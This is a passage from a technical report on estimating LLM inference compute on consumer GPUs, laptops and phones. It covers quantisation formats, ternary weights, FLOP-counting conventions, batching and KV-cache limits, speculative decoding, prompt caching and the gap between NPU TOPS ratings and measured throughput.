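"Quantisation" refers to several techniques that affect a FLOP count differently. The M1 Pro results are an example of weight-only quantisation. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide describes this method, in which the program stores the weights in fewer bits and converts them back for the computation. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the values that pass from layer to layer.

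The matrix multiplication is the same as before, so the standard FLOP count doesn't change. That count leaves out unpacking the weights, which includes separating the packed codes, converting them and applying the scales. In decode, the chip unpacks each weight for a single multiply-accumulate, so the uncounted work can be about as large as the counted work. In prefill, the chip can use each unpacked weight for many tokens, but it usually processes a long prompt in pieces and unpacks the weights again for each piece.

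In prefill, the M1 Pro's compute utilisation fell from 81% of its measured peak at 16 bits to 68% in Q4_K_M. Both figures exclude the output layer. The chip was probably just as busy, but it spent part of its time unpacking weights, which utilisation doesn't count. In decode, utilisation rose from about 3% to 6% because the same arithmetic took less time.

For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the total time falls from 10.7 seconds to 6.4, and compute utilisation rises from 8–9% to 14–16%. The number of counted operations stays the same, but an estimate based on running time and a fixed utilisation would be 40% lower for the quantised model.

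### Arithmetic in 8 or 4 bits

A chip can also multiply the small codes directly if the program quantises the activations too. In the example above, the weight codes were 1, −7, 3 and 0, with a scale of 0.1. Suppose the inputs are 1.4, 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0. With a scale of 0.2, their codes are 7, 3, −2 and 5. The chip multiplies the pairs of codes and adds the products:

(1 × 7) + (−7 × 3) + (3 × −2) + (0 × 5) = −20

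Multiplying by both scales gives −20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.40, compared with −0.344 for the original weights. There are as many multiplications and additions inside the block as at 16 bits, but each takes less circuitry and energy.

A strict FLOP count includes only floating-point operations, so it would leave out integer operations but include operations in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format for its Blackwell chips. Two 4-bit models could therefore do the same job with the same number of multiplications and have very different FLOP totals. Most people avoid this by applying the two-FLOP rule to both, which in effect counts operations of any kind.

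The file format doesn't determine which arithmetic the chip uses. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) compared 16-bit weights with Q8_0 on two machines. With Q8_0, prefill on an RTX 4090 rose from 7,602 to 13,308 tokens per second, probably because llama.cpp switched to the card's 8-bit tensor cores. Apple's M3 Ultra has no direct equivalent of those cores, and its prefill speed barely changed, from 3,636 to 3,680 tokens per second. Qwen's description of llama.cpp as weight-only is therefore out of date for recent NVIDIA cards. Singh and colleagues warn that on chips without 4-bit units, software silently converts 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits, so only the memory saving remains.

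AI-Radar's *Optimizing LLM Inference*, a news item about a llama.cpp benchmark, gives the cleanest comparison of native 4-bit arithmetic with weight-only quantisation, though it is second-hand. The benchmark compares two consecutive versions of llama.cpp on an RTX 5090, and only the later one supports native NVFP4. Both ran the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from a "4-bit" file of 17.5 GiB, or about 5.6 bits per weight. Prefill for a 512-token prompt rose by 68%, from 3,295 to 5,547 tokens per second, and decode speed stayed the same, as the roofline model predicts when arithmetic gets faster but the program reads the same bytes. NVIDIA claims a smaller gain, up to 25% faster prompt processing, from native support for another 4-bit format, MXFP4, in llama.cpp.

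In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested Qwen3-8B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight on an RTX 5090. The card served eight requests at a time, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of up to 512.

| Format | Output tokens/s | Time to first token (ms) | Energy (Wh per million output tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 260 | 1,538 | 403 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 314 | 1,030 | 325 |
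| NVFP4 weights and activations | 411 | 450 | 239 |

Smaller weights raised throughput by 21%, and native 4-bit arithmetic raised it by another 31%. Native arithmetic helps more with long prompts like these because prefill is much of the work. A single user with a short question would gain less from it.

*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports 151 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 on an RTX 5090, compared with 92 at 16 bits. This is not evidence for native 4-bit arithmetic, because the NVFP4 runs used 16-bit activations and only the weights were quantised. The 4-bit and 16-bit runs also used different software, and when Javat and Kazakov switched the NVFP4 model to an older backend, its speed fell to 93 tokens per second.

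*Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, a user's post on NVIDIA's forum, reports that NVFP4 was 29% to 34% faster than an 8-bit format on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. The 8-bit model is 30.9 GB, 1.32 times the size of the 23.4 GB NVFP4 model, so the smaller file could account for the whole gain in decode speed.

Memory capacity also affects the speedup from using fewer bits. *ReQAT* (2026) reports speedups of up to 3.93 times for NVFP4 over 16 bits on a DGX Spark, partly because the smaller model left room to process more requests together. When both versions fitted in memory at the same batch size on NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip, the speedup was 1.8 to 1.9 times, which *ReQAT* attributes mainly to 4-bit arithmetic.

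Native arithmetic can speed up decode when the limit is unpacking the weights, not memory. *MCAP* (2026) decoded Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on a T4, an older data-centre card, at 47.7 tokens per second with 8-bit activations and 16.7 with 16-bit ones. The paper says the gap widens with model size because more of the work is bandwidth-bound. That explanation is doubtful because both versions read 4-bit weights. Conversion and arithmetic probably held back the 16-bit version.

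Even native arithmetic has some overhead from the scales. Each block has its own scale, so the chip has to rescale the subtotal after every block instead of adding integer products across the whole row. *APEX4* (2026) ran a program for 4-bit weights and activations on four NVIDIA cards that do this rescaling in their general-purpose units. The A100 had the highest 4-bit peak of the four, 1,248 TOPS, and the most memory bandwidth, but it gained the least over 16-bit arithmetic because its general-purpose units are slow relative to its tensor cores. The RTX 3090 has less than half the A100's 4-bit peak, but it gained more because its general-purpose units are faster relative to its tensor cores.

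### Ternary weights and lookup tables

Ternary models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1. A weight with three possible values carries about 1.58 bits of information, so engineers call these 1.58-bit models. Multiplying an input by such a weight means copying it, changing its sign or skipping it, so the remaining arithmetic is mostly addition.

Lookup methods remove multiplications differently. Four weights that can each be only −1 or 1 have 16 possible combinations. The program can calculate all 16 results for a group of four inputs and save them in a table. For each row of the matrix, it then uses the row's four weight bits to look up the right result, so one lookup and one addition replace four multiplications and their additions. Building the table takes some computation, but thousands of rows can share it.

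The two-FLOP rule gives ternary and lookup models the same total as an ordinary model of the same size, even though they eliminate most of the multiplications. A literal count of floating-point operations is almost zero because it leaves out the billions of additions or lookups the chip still performs.

Ternary weights are meant to avoid multiplication, but a graphics card may multiply by them anyway because its matrix units are so fast. *BitPrefill* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter ternary model on an RTX 4090 with a 512-token prompt. The existing ternary software took 41.1 milliseconds for prefill, the same as the 16-bit version, but cut decode time from 11.8 milliseconds to 5.7. BitPrefill's own method reduced prefill to 28.9 milliseconds by using the card's tensor cores to multiply the ternary weights by 4-bit activations.

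### How the convention sets the total

Ternary networks also appear in particle physics. Krause, Wang and Winterhalder (2026), in *BitHEP*, converted parts of several physics networks to ternary weights and counted the operations by type. For one input, an ordinary layer takes 2 × inputs × outputs FLOP. Their ternary layer takes:

- floating-point operations: 3 × outputs + inputs + 1
- integer additions: outputs × (inputs − 1), at most
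- sign operations: outputs × inputs

The floating-point operations quantise the input, rescale the output and add a bias term. The number of integer additions is a maximum because zero weights require no addition.

To get a single total, Krause and colleagues count ten integer additions as one FLOP and leave out sign operations. They consider this conservative and estimate that one FLOP is equivalent to 10 to 30 integer additions, depending on the hardware.

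For a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, the ordinary version takes 500,000 FLOP. The ternary version takes 2,001 floating-point operations, up to 249,500 integer additions and 250,000 sign operations. If ten additions count as one FLOP and sign operations are left out, the ternary total is 5.4% of the ordinary layer's. If 30 additions count as one FLOP, it is 2.1%. If every operation counts as one FLOP, including the sign operations, it is 100.3%.

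The same choice matters for the two blocks they converted in a network that classifies particle jets. The percentages below compare each ternary block with the original and use the study's operation counts:

| Convention | Particle attention block | Channel attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations only | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| 30 integer additions = 1 FLOP, signs free | 39.5% | 32.8% |
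| 10 integer additions = 1 FLOP, signs free (the study's choice) | 41.5% | 34.2% |
| Every operation counts as one | 101.0% | 87.4% |

Counting an addition as a tenth or a thirtieth of a FLOP makes little difference here, because much of the remaining work in these blocks is floating-point. But counting integer and sign operations in full removes most or all of the apparent saving.

None of these totals matches what the chip did in the experiments. Current GPUs have no efficient ternary arithmetic, so Krause and colleagues limited the weights to three values but ran the matrix multiplications at 32 or 64 bits. They tested the networks' accuracy and left speed for later work. The jet classifier's accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 83.4%.

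### Should an 8-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

The argument for counting every operation equally is that a company can't bring a model below a threshold by changing its number format, and a regulator doesn't need to know which chip ran the model. The EU's rules for training compute count operations this way.

Equal counting also suits tracking what a model can do, because quantisation often changes that very little. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, moving Qwen3-8B from 16 bits to NVFP4 lowered its score from 77.3% to 75.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 89.0% to 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gemma3-12B lost more, about four percentage points on each test. Weighting by bits would cut the counted compute of both models by about three quarters.

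The argument for weighting operations by bit length is that a FLOP count should reflect the hardware used. If a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, counting both equally makes the same chip seem twice as large when it runs at 8 bits. US export controls correct for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by their bit length to calculate its total processing performance (TPP).

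Weighting operations by bit width is harder for a running model than for a chip's specification. Q4_K_M stores about 4.9 bits per weight, but the M1 Pro converts the weights and multiplies at higher precision. Weighting by the stored bits would therefore cut the count by 70%, even though each multiplication takes no less work than in the 16-bit version. Weighting by the precision of the arithmetic would avoid this but require knowing the chip and the software version, since the same Q8_0 file can run differently on an Apple chip and an NVIDIA card.

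Peak throughput is not exactly inversely proportional to bit length. The RTX 3090's 4-bit integer peak is 568 TOPS, which is four times its 16-bit peak with 16-bit running totals and eight times its 16-bit peak with 32-bit totals. Weighting each operation by its bit length would be right in the first case and wrong by a factor of two in the second.

For inference on consumer devices, equal counting is the better basis for a total because it needs the fewest assumptions. The total should come with the number formats used for storage and arithmetic, or with separate counts for each type of operation, as in *BitHEP*. Krause and colleagues' separate counts made it possible to recalculate their 41.5% as 101%.

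## One graphics card serving one request or many

Quantisation raises arithmetic intensity by shrinking the weights. Batching raises it by using each weight for several sequences every time the card reads it.

When every sequence in the batch generates one token, the pass takes 2 × parameters × batch size operations and reads parameters × bytes per parameter. The parameter count cancels, as *How fast can an LLM go?* shows, which leaves:

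intensity of the weight reads = 2 × batch size ÷ bytes per parameter

Arithmetic becomes the limit when this reaches the ridge point:

crossover batch size = ridge point × bytes per parameter ÷ 2

With the 16-bit compute peak that Bi and colleagues measured, the RTX 3090's ridge point is between 71 and 118 FLOP per byte, probably near the lower end. At 16 bits per weight, the crossover is therefore between 71 and 118 sequences. At 4 bits per weight, with the multiplication still done at 16 bits, it falls to between 18 and 30. The scales in a real 4-bit format raise it, to between 22 and 36 for Q4_K_M.

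*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) tested the formula on the output layer alone, doubling the batch until arithmetic replaced memory bandwidth as the limit. On the A10G, a data-centre card of the RTX 3090's generation, the formula predicts a crossover at 117 sequences, and the measured crossover was between 128 and 256. On the A100, it predicts 183, and the measured crossover was between 256 and 512. The paper attributes the difference to bytes that the formula leaves out, such as the layer's inputs and outputs, so the crossovers given above may be somewhat too low.

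The two crossovers also explain why weight-only quantisation stops helping as the batch grows. Up to about 18 sequences, 4-bit weights should give the full fourfold speedup over 16-bit weights. Beyond that, the 4-bit version is compute-bound while the 16-bit version still gains throughput from added sequences, and by 71 to 118 sequences the two should be equally fast. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) cites a matching result for Marlin, a set of routines first written for the RTX 3090's generation of chips, which keeps a close to fourfold speedup for batches of up to 16 to 32. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found a smaller advantage at 64 sequences and none at 256. For whole models, *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports speedups of 1.35 to 2.12 times for a single sequence and 1.02 times for Gemma 3 12B at a batch size of 256.

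### Each sequence brings its own cache

Sequences in a batch share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache, so the total cache size is the size for one sequence multiplied by the batch size. Llama 3 8B's cache takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 0.27 GB per sequence at 2,048 tokens and 2.15 GB at 16,384. The RTX 3090 has 24 GB for the weights and all the caches. The table leaves out the program's working memory.

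| Weights | Tokens per sequence | Sequences that fit | Cache reads exceed weight reads from | Crossover for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 16 GB | 2,048 | 29 | 60 | 71–118 |
| 16-bit, 16 GB | 16,384 | 3 | 8 | 71–118 |
| 4-bit, 4 GB | 2,048 | 74 | 15 | 18–30 |
| 4-bit, 4 GB | 16,384 | 9 | 2 | 18–30 |

With 16-bit weights, the card runs out of memory long before it reaches the crossover. With 4-bit weights and short texts, it can reach the crossover, but by then it spends more time reading caches than weights. With 4-bit weights and long texts, reading caches takes longer than reading weights from the second sequence on, and nine sequences fill the memory.

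A larger batch doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of cache reads, because sequences can't use each other's keys and values. In Llama 3 8B, groups of four attention heads share one set of keys and values, so each 2-byte number is used in four multiply-accumulates, or eight operations. That is 4 FLOP per byte, far below the card's ridge point.

If the card ran at 936 GB/s and 66.2 TFLOP/s and did the weight multiplications and the attention one after the other, Llama 3 8B with 4-bit weights would decode at these speeds:

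| Sequences | Tokens each | Weights (ms per pass) | Cache (ms per pass) | Tokens/s, all sequences | Compute utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 219 | 5% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1,218 | 29% |
| 18 | 2,048 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1,892 | 46% |
| 74 | 2,048 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 1,892 | 46% |
| 9 | 16,384 | 4.3 | 20.6 | 361 | 9% |

Utilisation here counts only the weight multiplications. From 18 sequences on, the time taken by both parts of the pass grows in proportion to the batch size, so total speed stops rising while the card is using less than half its peak compute. Nine long sequences use barely more of the card's compute than one short sequence.

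Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, examined the same plateau on an H100 using the chip's hardware counters. Throughput for OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, rose only 34-fold between one sequence and 256, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. In the smaller OPT-1.3B, attention grew from about 5% of decode time to over 40% as the batch grew, while attention's intensity stayed between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte. They conclude that saturated memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, causes the plateau. That conclusion applies only partly to newer models, because none of the four models they tested has a cache as compact as Llama 3 8B's. Llama 2 7B, for example, stores four times as many bytes per token.

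Some recent designs shrink the cache much further. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* calculates a cache of 4,608 MiB for Qwen3-4B at 32,768 tokens but 756 MiB for Gemma 3 4B, because 29 of Gemma's 34 layers keep at most the last 1,024 tokens. Granite 4.0 H Micro, with four ordinary attention layers, needs 293 MiB. The cache formula therefore applies to each layer separately, and the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how many sequences a card can hold.

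Storing the cache in fewer bits also helps. *ResidualQuant* (2026) compressed the cache of Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times per token and keeps a cache for each run. On an RTX 5090 with a context of about 16,000 tokens, generation speed for a single sequence rose from 18 to 67 tokens per second. Across three cards, the largest batch that fit in memory became four to eight times as large.

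### Batch sizes measured on consumer cards

Knoop and Holtmann raised the number of simultaneous requests on three cards from NVIDIA's RTX 50 series. They ran Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 with vLLM 0.12, a widely used program for serving many requests. Prompts had a median of 256 tokens, and answers could run to 256. The figures are output tokens per second for all requests together:

| Card | 32 requests | 64 requests | 128 requests |
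|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 2,677 | 4,678 | 6,894 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1,987 | 2,899 | 3,554 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,249 | 1,798 | 2,114 |

Going from 32 to 128 concurrent requests raised throughput by a factor of 2.6 on the RTX 5090 and 1.7 on the RTX 5060 Ti. Each user of the RTX 5090 got about 54 tokens per second at 128 requests, down from 84 at 32. The sweep has no figure for a single request, so it doesn't show the total gain from batching. The crossover of 18 to 30 sequences doesn't apply to this sweep, because NVFP4 quantises activations as well as weights and the cards multiply at 4 bits.

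With prompts of about 2,000 tokens and three interchangeable fine-tuned adapters, the RTX 5060 Ti produced 366 tokens per second at 16 requests, 409 at 32 and 411 at 64. Each user received 19.5 tokens per second at both 32 and 64 requests. Dividing the total by that speed gives about 21 requests in progress, while the rest were queued. The average time to the first token rose from 0.4 seconds at 16 requests to 37 seconds at 64. The caches of 21 such requests take 6 to 8 GB, so the 16 GB card had probably run out of memory. The number of requests sent to a server is therefore only an upper limit on its batch size.

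Measurements on the RTX 3090 itself are rougher. A user's post, *Performance of llama.cpp in batch processing mode*, reports that batching raised throughput to about 15 times that of a single request for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in Q4_K_M. Throughput fell when the batch size reached 256. The gain is larger than the 8.6 times calculated for Llama 3 8B, which is plausible because the test used very short texts and all the sequences shared a prompt.

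Arcee AI tested its Trinity Nano model on the same card. For one request, Arcee AI's *llama.cpp Benchmarks* give about 150 tokens per second at 16 bits and 185 in Q4_K_M. For eight requests, its *vLLM Benchmarks* give 736 at 16 bits and 1,016 with 4-bit weights, and the maximum throughput was 1,446 and 1,711 respectively. The advantage of 4-bit weights shrank from 38% at eight requests to 18% at the maximum, in line with the crossover argument. However, Trinity Nano is a mixture-of-experts model, so the tokens in a batch go to different sub-networks and share fewer weight reads than they would in an ordinary model.

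In the vLLM runs, the program used 23,556 MiB of graphics memory with 16-bit weights and 23,594 MiB with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit model is much smaller. vLLM reserves most of the card's memory in advance and uses what the weights don't fill for caches, so one can't infer the model's size or the batch size from memory use.

### When a home user runs a batch

One person typing into a chat window produces a batch size of one. Larger batches on home hardware come mostly from software that sends several requests at once for the user. A coding agent may split a job among several copies of itself that read and edit different files at the same time. In repeated sampling, a program generates many answers to one question and picks one by majority vote or by running a test.

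*Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023) used batching to speed up a single answer. The model wrote a short outline, then expanded all the points in parallel. On an RTX 3090, three 7-billion-parameter models answered 1.94 to 2.40 times as fast on average, but the method was little use for maths questions, where each step depends on the one before.

Repeated sampling needs less memory than separate conversations, because all the samples start from the same prompt. The documentation of llama.cpp's batch test, ggml-org's *llama.cpp/example/batched-bench*, gives the number of tokens in the cache for both cases:

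separate prompts: batch size × (prompt + output)

shared prompt: prompt + batch size × output

When a graphics card generates sixteen 500-token answers to the same 2,000-token prompt, the key-value cache holds 40,000 tokens if each answer keeps its own copy of the prompt and 10,000 if they share one. For Llama 3 8B, sharing reduces the cache from 5.2 GB to 1.3 GB. Sharing also lets the card process the prompt once instead of 16 times.

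A household or small-office server can batch requests from different people only if they arrive close together, because requests must overlap to share weight reads. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) reports that efficiency fell sharply when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on one RTX 5090 received many requests at exactly the same moment. According to the paper, real users rarely send requests simultaneously, so they would notice less of a slowdown. A family server probably spends most of its active time at a batch size of one or two, with compute utilisation close to that of a single-user machine.

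When requests overlap, servers often combine the two phases of inference, prefill and decode. *How fast can an LLM go?* describes how vLLM's default scheduler first gives each ongoing answer its next token, then fills the rest of the pass with part of another request's prompt. Processing the prompt uses arithmetic units that decode would have left idle. Because both phases share a pass, nobody can divide the running time between them and apply a separate utilisation figure to each.

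### Speculative decoding

A single user can get some of the benefit of a batch through speculative decoding, which gives the large model several tokens of the same text to process at once. A round with four drafted tokens works like this:

1. A small, fast model, the draft model, writes the next four tokens one after another.
2. The large model takes the last token of the text and the four drafts as five positions in a single pass, as if they were a short prompt. At each position it makes its own prediction of the next token.
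3. The program compares the drafts with these predictions in order and keeps them up to the first one it rejects.
4. It adds one token from the large model, either in place of the rejected draft or, if all four passed, after the last one.

Each round therefore yields between one and five tokens. If every draft has a 70% chance of acceptance once those before it have passed, the average is:

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ = 2.77 tokens

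The large model computed five positions for these 2.77 tokens, so it performed 5 ÷ 2.77 = 1.8 times its usual FLOP per output token. If the draft model is a tenth the size of the large one, its four tokens require as much compute as 0.4 of a large-model token, which raises the total to 5.4 ÷ 2.77 = 1.95 times.

On a memory-bound card, speculative decoding generates text faster even though it does nearly twice the arithmetic per token. Checking five positions takes about as long as decoding one token, because the card reads the weights once in either case. Including the draft model's four short passes, a round takes about as long as 1.4 ordinary steps and yields 2.77 tokens on average, so text appears 2.77 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2 times as fast. Multiplying the running time by the usual utilisation would therefore give half the normal compute, when the job used almost double.

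Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so using one leaves less for the other. With five positions per sequence, four to six sequences reach the RTX 3090's crossover for 4-bit weights. Beyond the crossover, every rejected draft adds time. *PAPI* (2025) calculated that for OPT-30B with a batch of 32, the weight multiplications became compute-bound when the speculation length exceeded six, or about 190 positions per pass.

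In practice, acceptance rates and the time spent drafting and checking vary a lot. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* tested six drafting methods on Qwen3-4B. With an ordinary draft model and four drafts per round, the large model accepted an average of 2.4 to 2.5 drafts, more than the 1.77 in the example, so it processed 1.4 to 1.5 positions per token kept. But decoding on an M2 Pro with 4-bit weights slowed from 57 to 32 tokens per second, because drafting and checking took more time than the accepted tokens saved. None of the six methods made a complete request faster on the two Apple machines, although their developers had reported speedups of two to six times, mostly on NVIDIA's server cards.

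DDTree wasted the most arithmetic. It drafts a branching set of 24 candidate tokens and keeps the best path through them. The large model accepted 3.5 to 3.6 drafted tokens per round. Counting the starting position and the extra token, it computed about 5.5 positions for each token it kept, and the discarded positions don't appear in the finished text.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching makes compute estimates based on the visible text too high. A chat program usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If the inference program has kept the KV cache from the previous turn, it can skip prefill for everything before the first changed token.

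Take a conversation of nine turns, each with 200 tokens from the user and 300 from the model. Without caching, the prompt of the ninth turn is 4,200 tokens long, and the model processes 22,500 tokens over the whole conversation. With caching it processes 4,500, a fifth as many. Someone who added up the lengths of all nine prompts and answers would get the first number in both cases. (The new tokens still attend to the cached ones, so the attention operations for them remain, as do the cache reads.)

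The Apple study found that keeping the cache between turns cut Qwen3-4B's running time by 33% at the third turn, 42% at the fifth and 57% at the ninth. All of the reduction came from prefill, and the model generated its answers no faster.

A new request has to match the cached one from the very beginning, so a program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions loses the saving at every request. The stored conversation also takes up memory between turns, and a server that is short of space may drop it.

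### The same text at four different costs

These techniques separate the compute used from everything an outsider can observe. Say a user sends a 3,000-token prompt and sees a 500-token answer from Llama 3 8B, with 4-bit weights, on the ideal RTX 3090 from the calculation above. The request could have run in any of these ways:

| How the request ran | Positions in the large model | Operations (trillions) | Time (s) | Compute utilisation |
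|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching or drafting | 3,500 | 56 | 3.1 | 27% |
| 2,800 prompt tokens already cached | 700 | 11 | 2.4 | 7% |
| Four drafts per round, 70% accepted | 3,900 | 68 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 16 samples, one shown | 11,000 | 176 | 6.5 | 41% |

The operation counts exclude attention, and the third row includes a draft model one-tenth the size of the large model. The totals differ by a factor of 16 for the same visible prompt and answer. Running time is also a poor guide to the number of operations, since the fastest of the four runs used more operations than the plain run and six times as many as the run with a cached prompt.

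Knoop and Holtmann's measurements show a similar mismatch between workloads. Their RTX 5090 produced 6,894 output tokens per second with 128 short requests and 411 with eight requests that had prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a ratio of about 17. If the answers ran to their full length, including the prompts brings the totals to around 13,800 and 7,000 tokens per second, a ratio of about two. The card drew 309 watts with the short requests and 353 with the long ones, so ranking the workloads by power draw would have put them in the wrong order.

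To make each request's compute calculable, the inference program would only need to log which models ran, including any draft model, and how many token positions each one processed. The count has to include rejected drafts and discarded samples but exclude prompt tokens taken from a cache. Multiplying each model's count by two FLOP per parameter gives the operations for the weights, and the context length at each position determines the operations for attention. The program already has to track all this to schedule its work. Batch size and running time are not needed for the total, but logging them too would allow compute utilisation to be calculated. Ordinary chat histories are not enough to calculate the total because they contain only the text that was kept.

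## Phone and laptop accelerators rated in TOPS

Without such a log, the easiest figure to find for a phone or laptop is its rating in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The rating usually describes the neural processor (NPU), a part of the chip built for matrix arithmetic. Multiplying the rating by running time can overestimate compute by hundreds of times.

### How manufacturers calculate TOPS

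The rating comes from the chip's design, not from a speed test. MediaTek's *How Is AI Performance (TOPS) Calculated on Genio Platform?* gives this formula, with the usual two operations per multiply-accumulate:

TOPS = multiply-accumulate units × 2 × clock rate in Hz ÷ 10¹²

In MediaTek's example, 1,024 units each perform two operations per cycle at 500 MHz, which gives 1.024 trillion operations per second, or about 1 TOPS. The formula assumes that every unit has work in every clock cycle, and it has no term for memory.

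MediaTek's ratings are for 8-bit integers. The same chip can have a different rating at another precision, or if the maker counts sparse operations. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* explains that a dense rating applies to ordinary matrices, whereas a sparse rating usually assumes that two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip skips those weights, but the rating still counts the skipped operations, so a chip with 50 dense TOPS at 8 bits is rated at 100 sparse TOPS. If speed also doubles each time the number of bits is halved, the same chip's ratings could range from 25 TOPS (16-bit, dense) to 200 (4-bit, sparse). Qualcomm mostly quotes dense figures, so it benefits when buyers distrust sparse ones, but ordinary language models do lack this pattern of zeros, and adding it tends to reduce accuracy.

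Apple rates the M4's NPU, the Neural Engine, at 38 TOPS. For *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, the blogger maderix bypassed Apple's public software and measured 19 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and almost the same speed at 8 bits. According to maderix, Apple reached 38 by following a convention of doubling the 16-bit figure, although the hardware converts 8-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) also says that all multiplication is done at 16 bits, but says the M1's engine has twice the throughput at 8 bits, so some programs may get an 8-bit speedup that maderix's tests missed.

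### The matrix units in Apple's A19

Since 2025, Apple has also put matrix units in its graphics cores, separate from the Neural Engine. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (Zakharko, 2025) tested them on an iPhone 17, whose A19 chip has five graphics cores. The test program repeatedly multiplied the same small matrices from on-chip storage, so main memory hardly affected the result. Zakharko ran the test several times outdoors on a cold evening, to help cool the phone, and kept the best result.

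The A19 reached about 7.5 TFLOP/s with 16-bit matrices and 13.5 TOPS with 8-bit ones. The 16-bit result matches MediaTek's formula if each core has 512 multiply-accumulate units and runs at 1.46 GHz, as Zakharko estimates. The article also lists 70 TFLOP/s and 130 TOPS for the M5 Max, a laptop chip, but these are extrapolations to 40 cores at a higher clock rate.

Zakharko calculates that one core would need 93 GB/s to run at full speed if it fetched every matrix from main memory. The M5's ten cores share about 150 GB/s, which is far too little to keep the matrix units busy during single-user decode. *BaseRT* (2026), which tested three inference programs on an M5 Pro, found that the matrix units made prefill faster but did not raise the bandwidth limit on decode.

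### Forty TOPS and 100 GB/s

Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements* for Copilot+ PCs, its category of Windows computers with built-in AI features, include an NPU with at least 40 TOPS. Suppose such a laptop has a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s and runs a model with 8-bit weights. The most it can do when decoding a single sequence is:

100 billion bytes per second × 2 operations per byte = 0.2 TOPS

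A laptop rated at 40 TOPS with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth can use at most 0.5% of its rating when it generates one token at a time with 8-bit weights, whatever the size of the model. An 8-billion-parameter model would produce at most 12.5 tokens per second. At that rate, an hour of decoding would take 720 trillion operations, compared with 144,000 trillion at the rated speed. The laptop's ridge point is 400 operations per byte, and each one-byte weight takes two operations per token, so a prompt needs about 200 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit.

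Real utilisation can be even lower. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) connected a Hailo-10H, an add-on NPU rated at 40 TOPS, to a Raspberry Pi 5. The NPU decoded a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B at 6.9 tokens per second, which uses about 0.02 TOPS, or 0.05% of the rating. Hailo's own published speed is nearly the same. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute the low speed mainly to the module's memory bandwidth, but reading the weights at that speed takes only about 6 GB/s, which seems low for a memory limit. They also mention delays in sending work to the NPU and layers that run on the Raspberry Pi's processor, and these may matter more.

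### Why a phone's NPU can lose to its CPU

*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the central processor (CPU), GPU and NPU of a Xiaomi 15 phone separately. The speeds below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 4-bit weights, run with llama.cpp on the CPU and GPU and with Qualcomm's GENIE software on the NPU.

| Processor | Measured peak compute | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
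|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | below 0.4 TOPS | 57–60 | 329 | 54 |
| GPU | 4.2 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 57–60 | 681 | 49 |
| NPU | 8.0 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 16.2 TOPS at 8 bits | 39.7 | 1,219 | 21 |

The NPU was fastest in prefill and slowest in decode. In prefill it performed between 3.2 and 3.8 TFLOP/s, depending on the output layer, or 40% to 47% of its measured 16-bit peak. In decode it performed 0.06 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of that peak. (The CPU's prefill speed requires at least 0.86 trillion operations per second, more than double its supposed peak. llama.cpp probably uses faster instructions than the peak test did.)

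The NPU's slower path to main memory explains only part of its poor decode speed. The weights take up about 0.9 GB, so the CPU read roughly 49 GB/s, over 80% of its measured bandwidth, while the NPU read about 19 GB/s, less than half of its own. GENIE reserves space for a long context, so it does unnecessary work for every token. Cai and colleagues estimate that this reduces decode speed by 20% to 24%. Another program, MLLM, reached 33 tokens per second on the same NPU using 16-bit integer activations.

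Better software might reverse the ranking. The NPU can also copy data into a small on-chip memory at 74 GB/s, which is faster than the CPU can access main memory, but this method is harder to program. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) found that a phone's NPU performed the main decode multiplication 1.55 to 1.67 times as fast as the CPU. Generating complete answers did not speed up in proportion, because the NPU had to hand other steps back to the CPU.

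Software affects prefill speed too. llama.cpp processed only 82 prompt tokens per second on the Xiaomi's NPU, about a fifteenth of GENIE's speed, because it used the NPU's vector unit instead of the much faster matrix unit that a TOPS rating describes.

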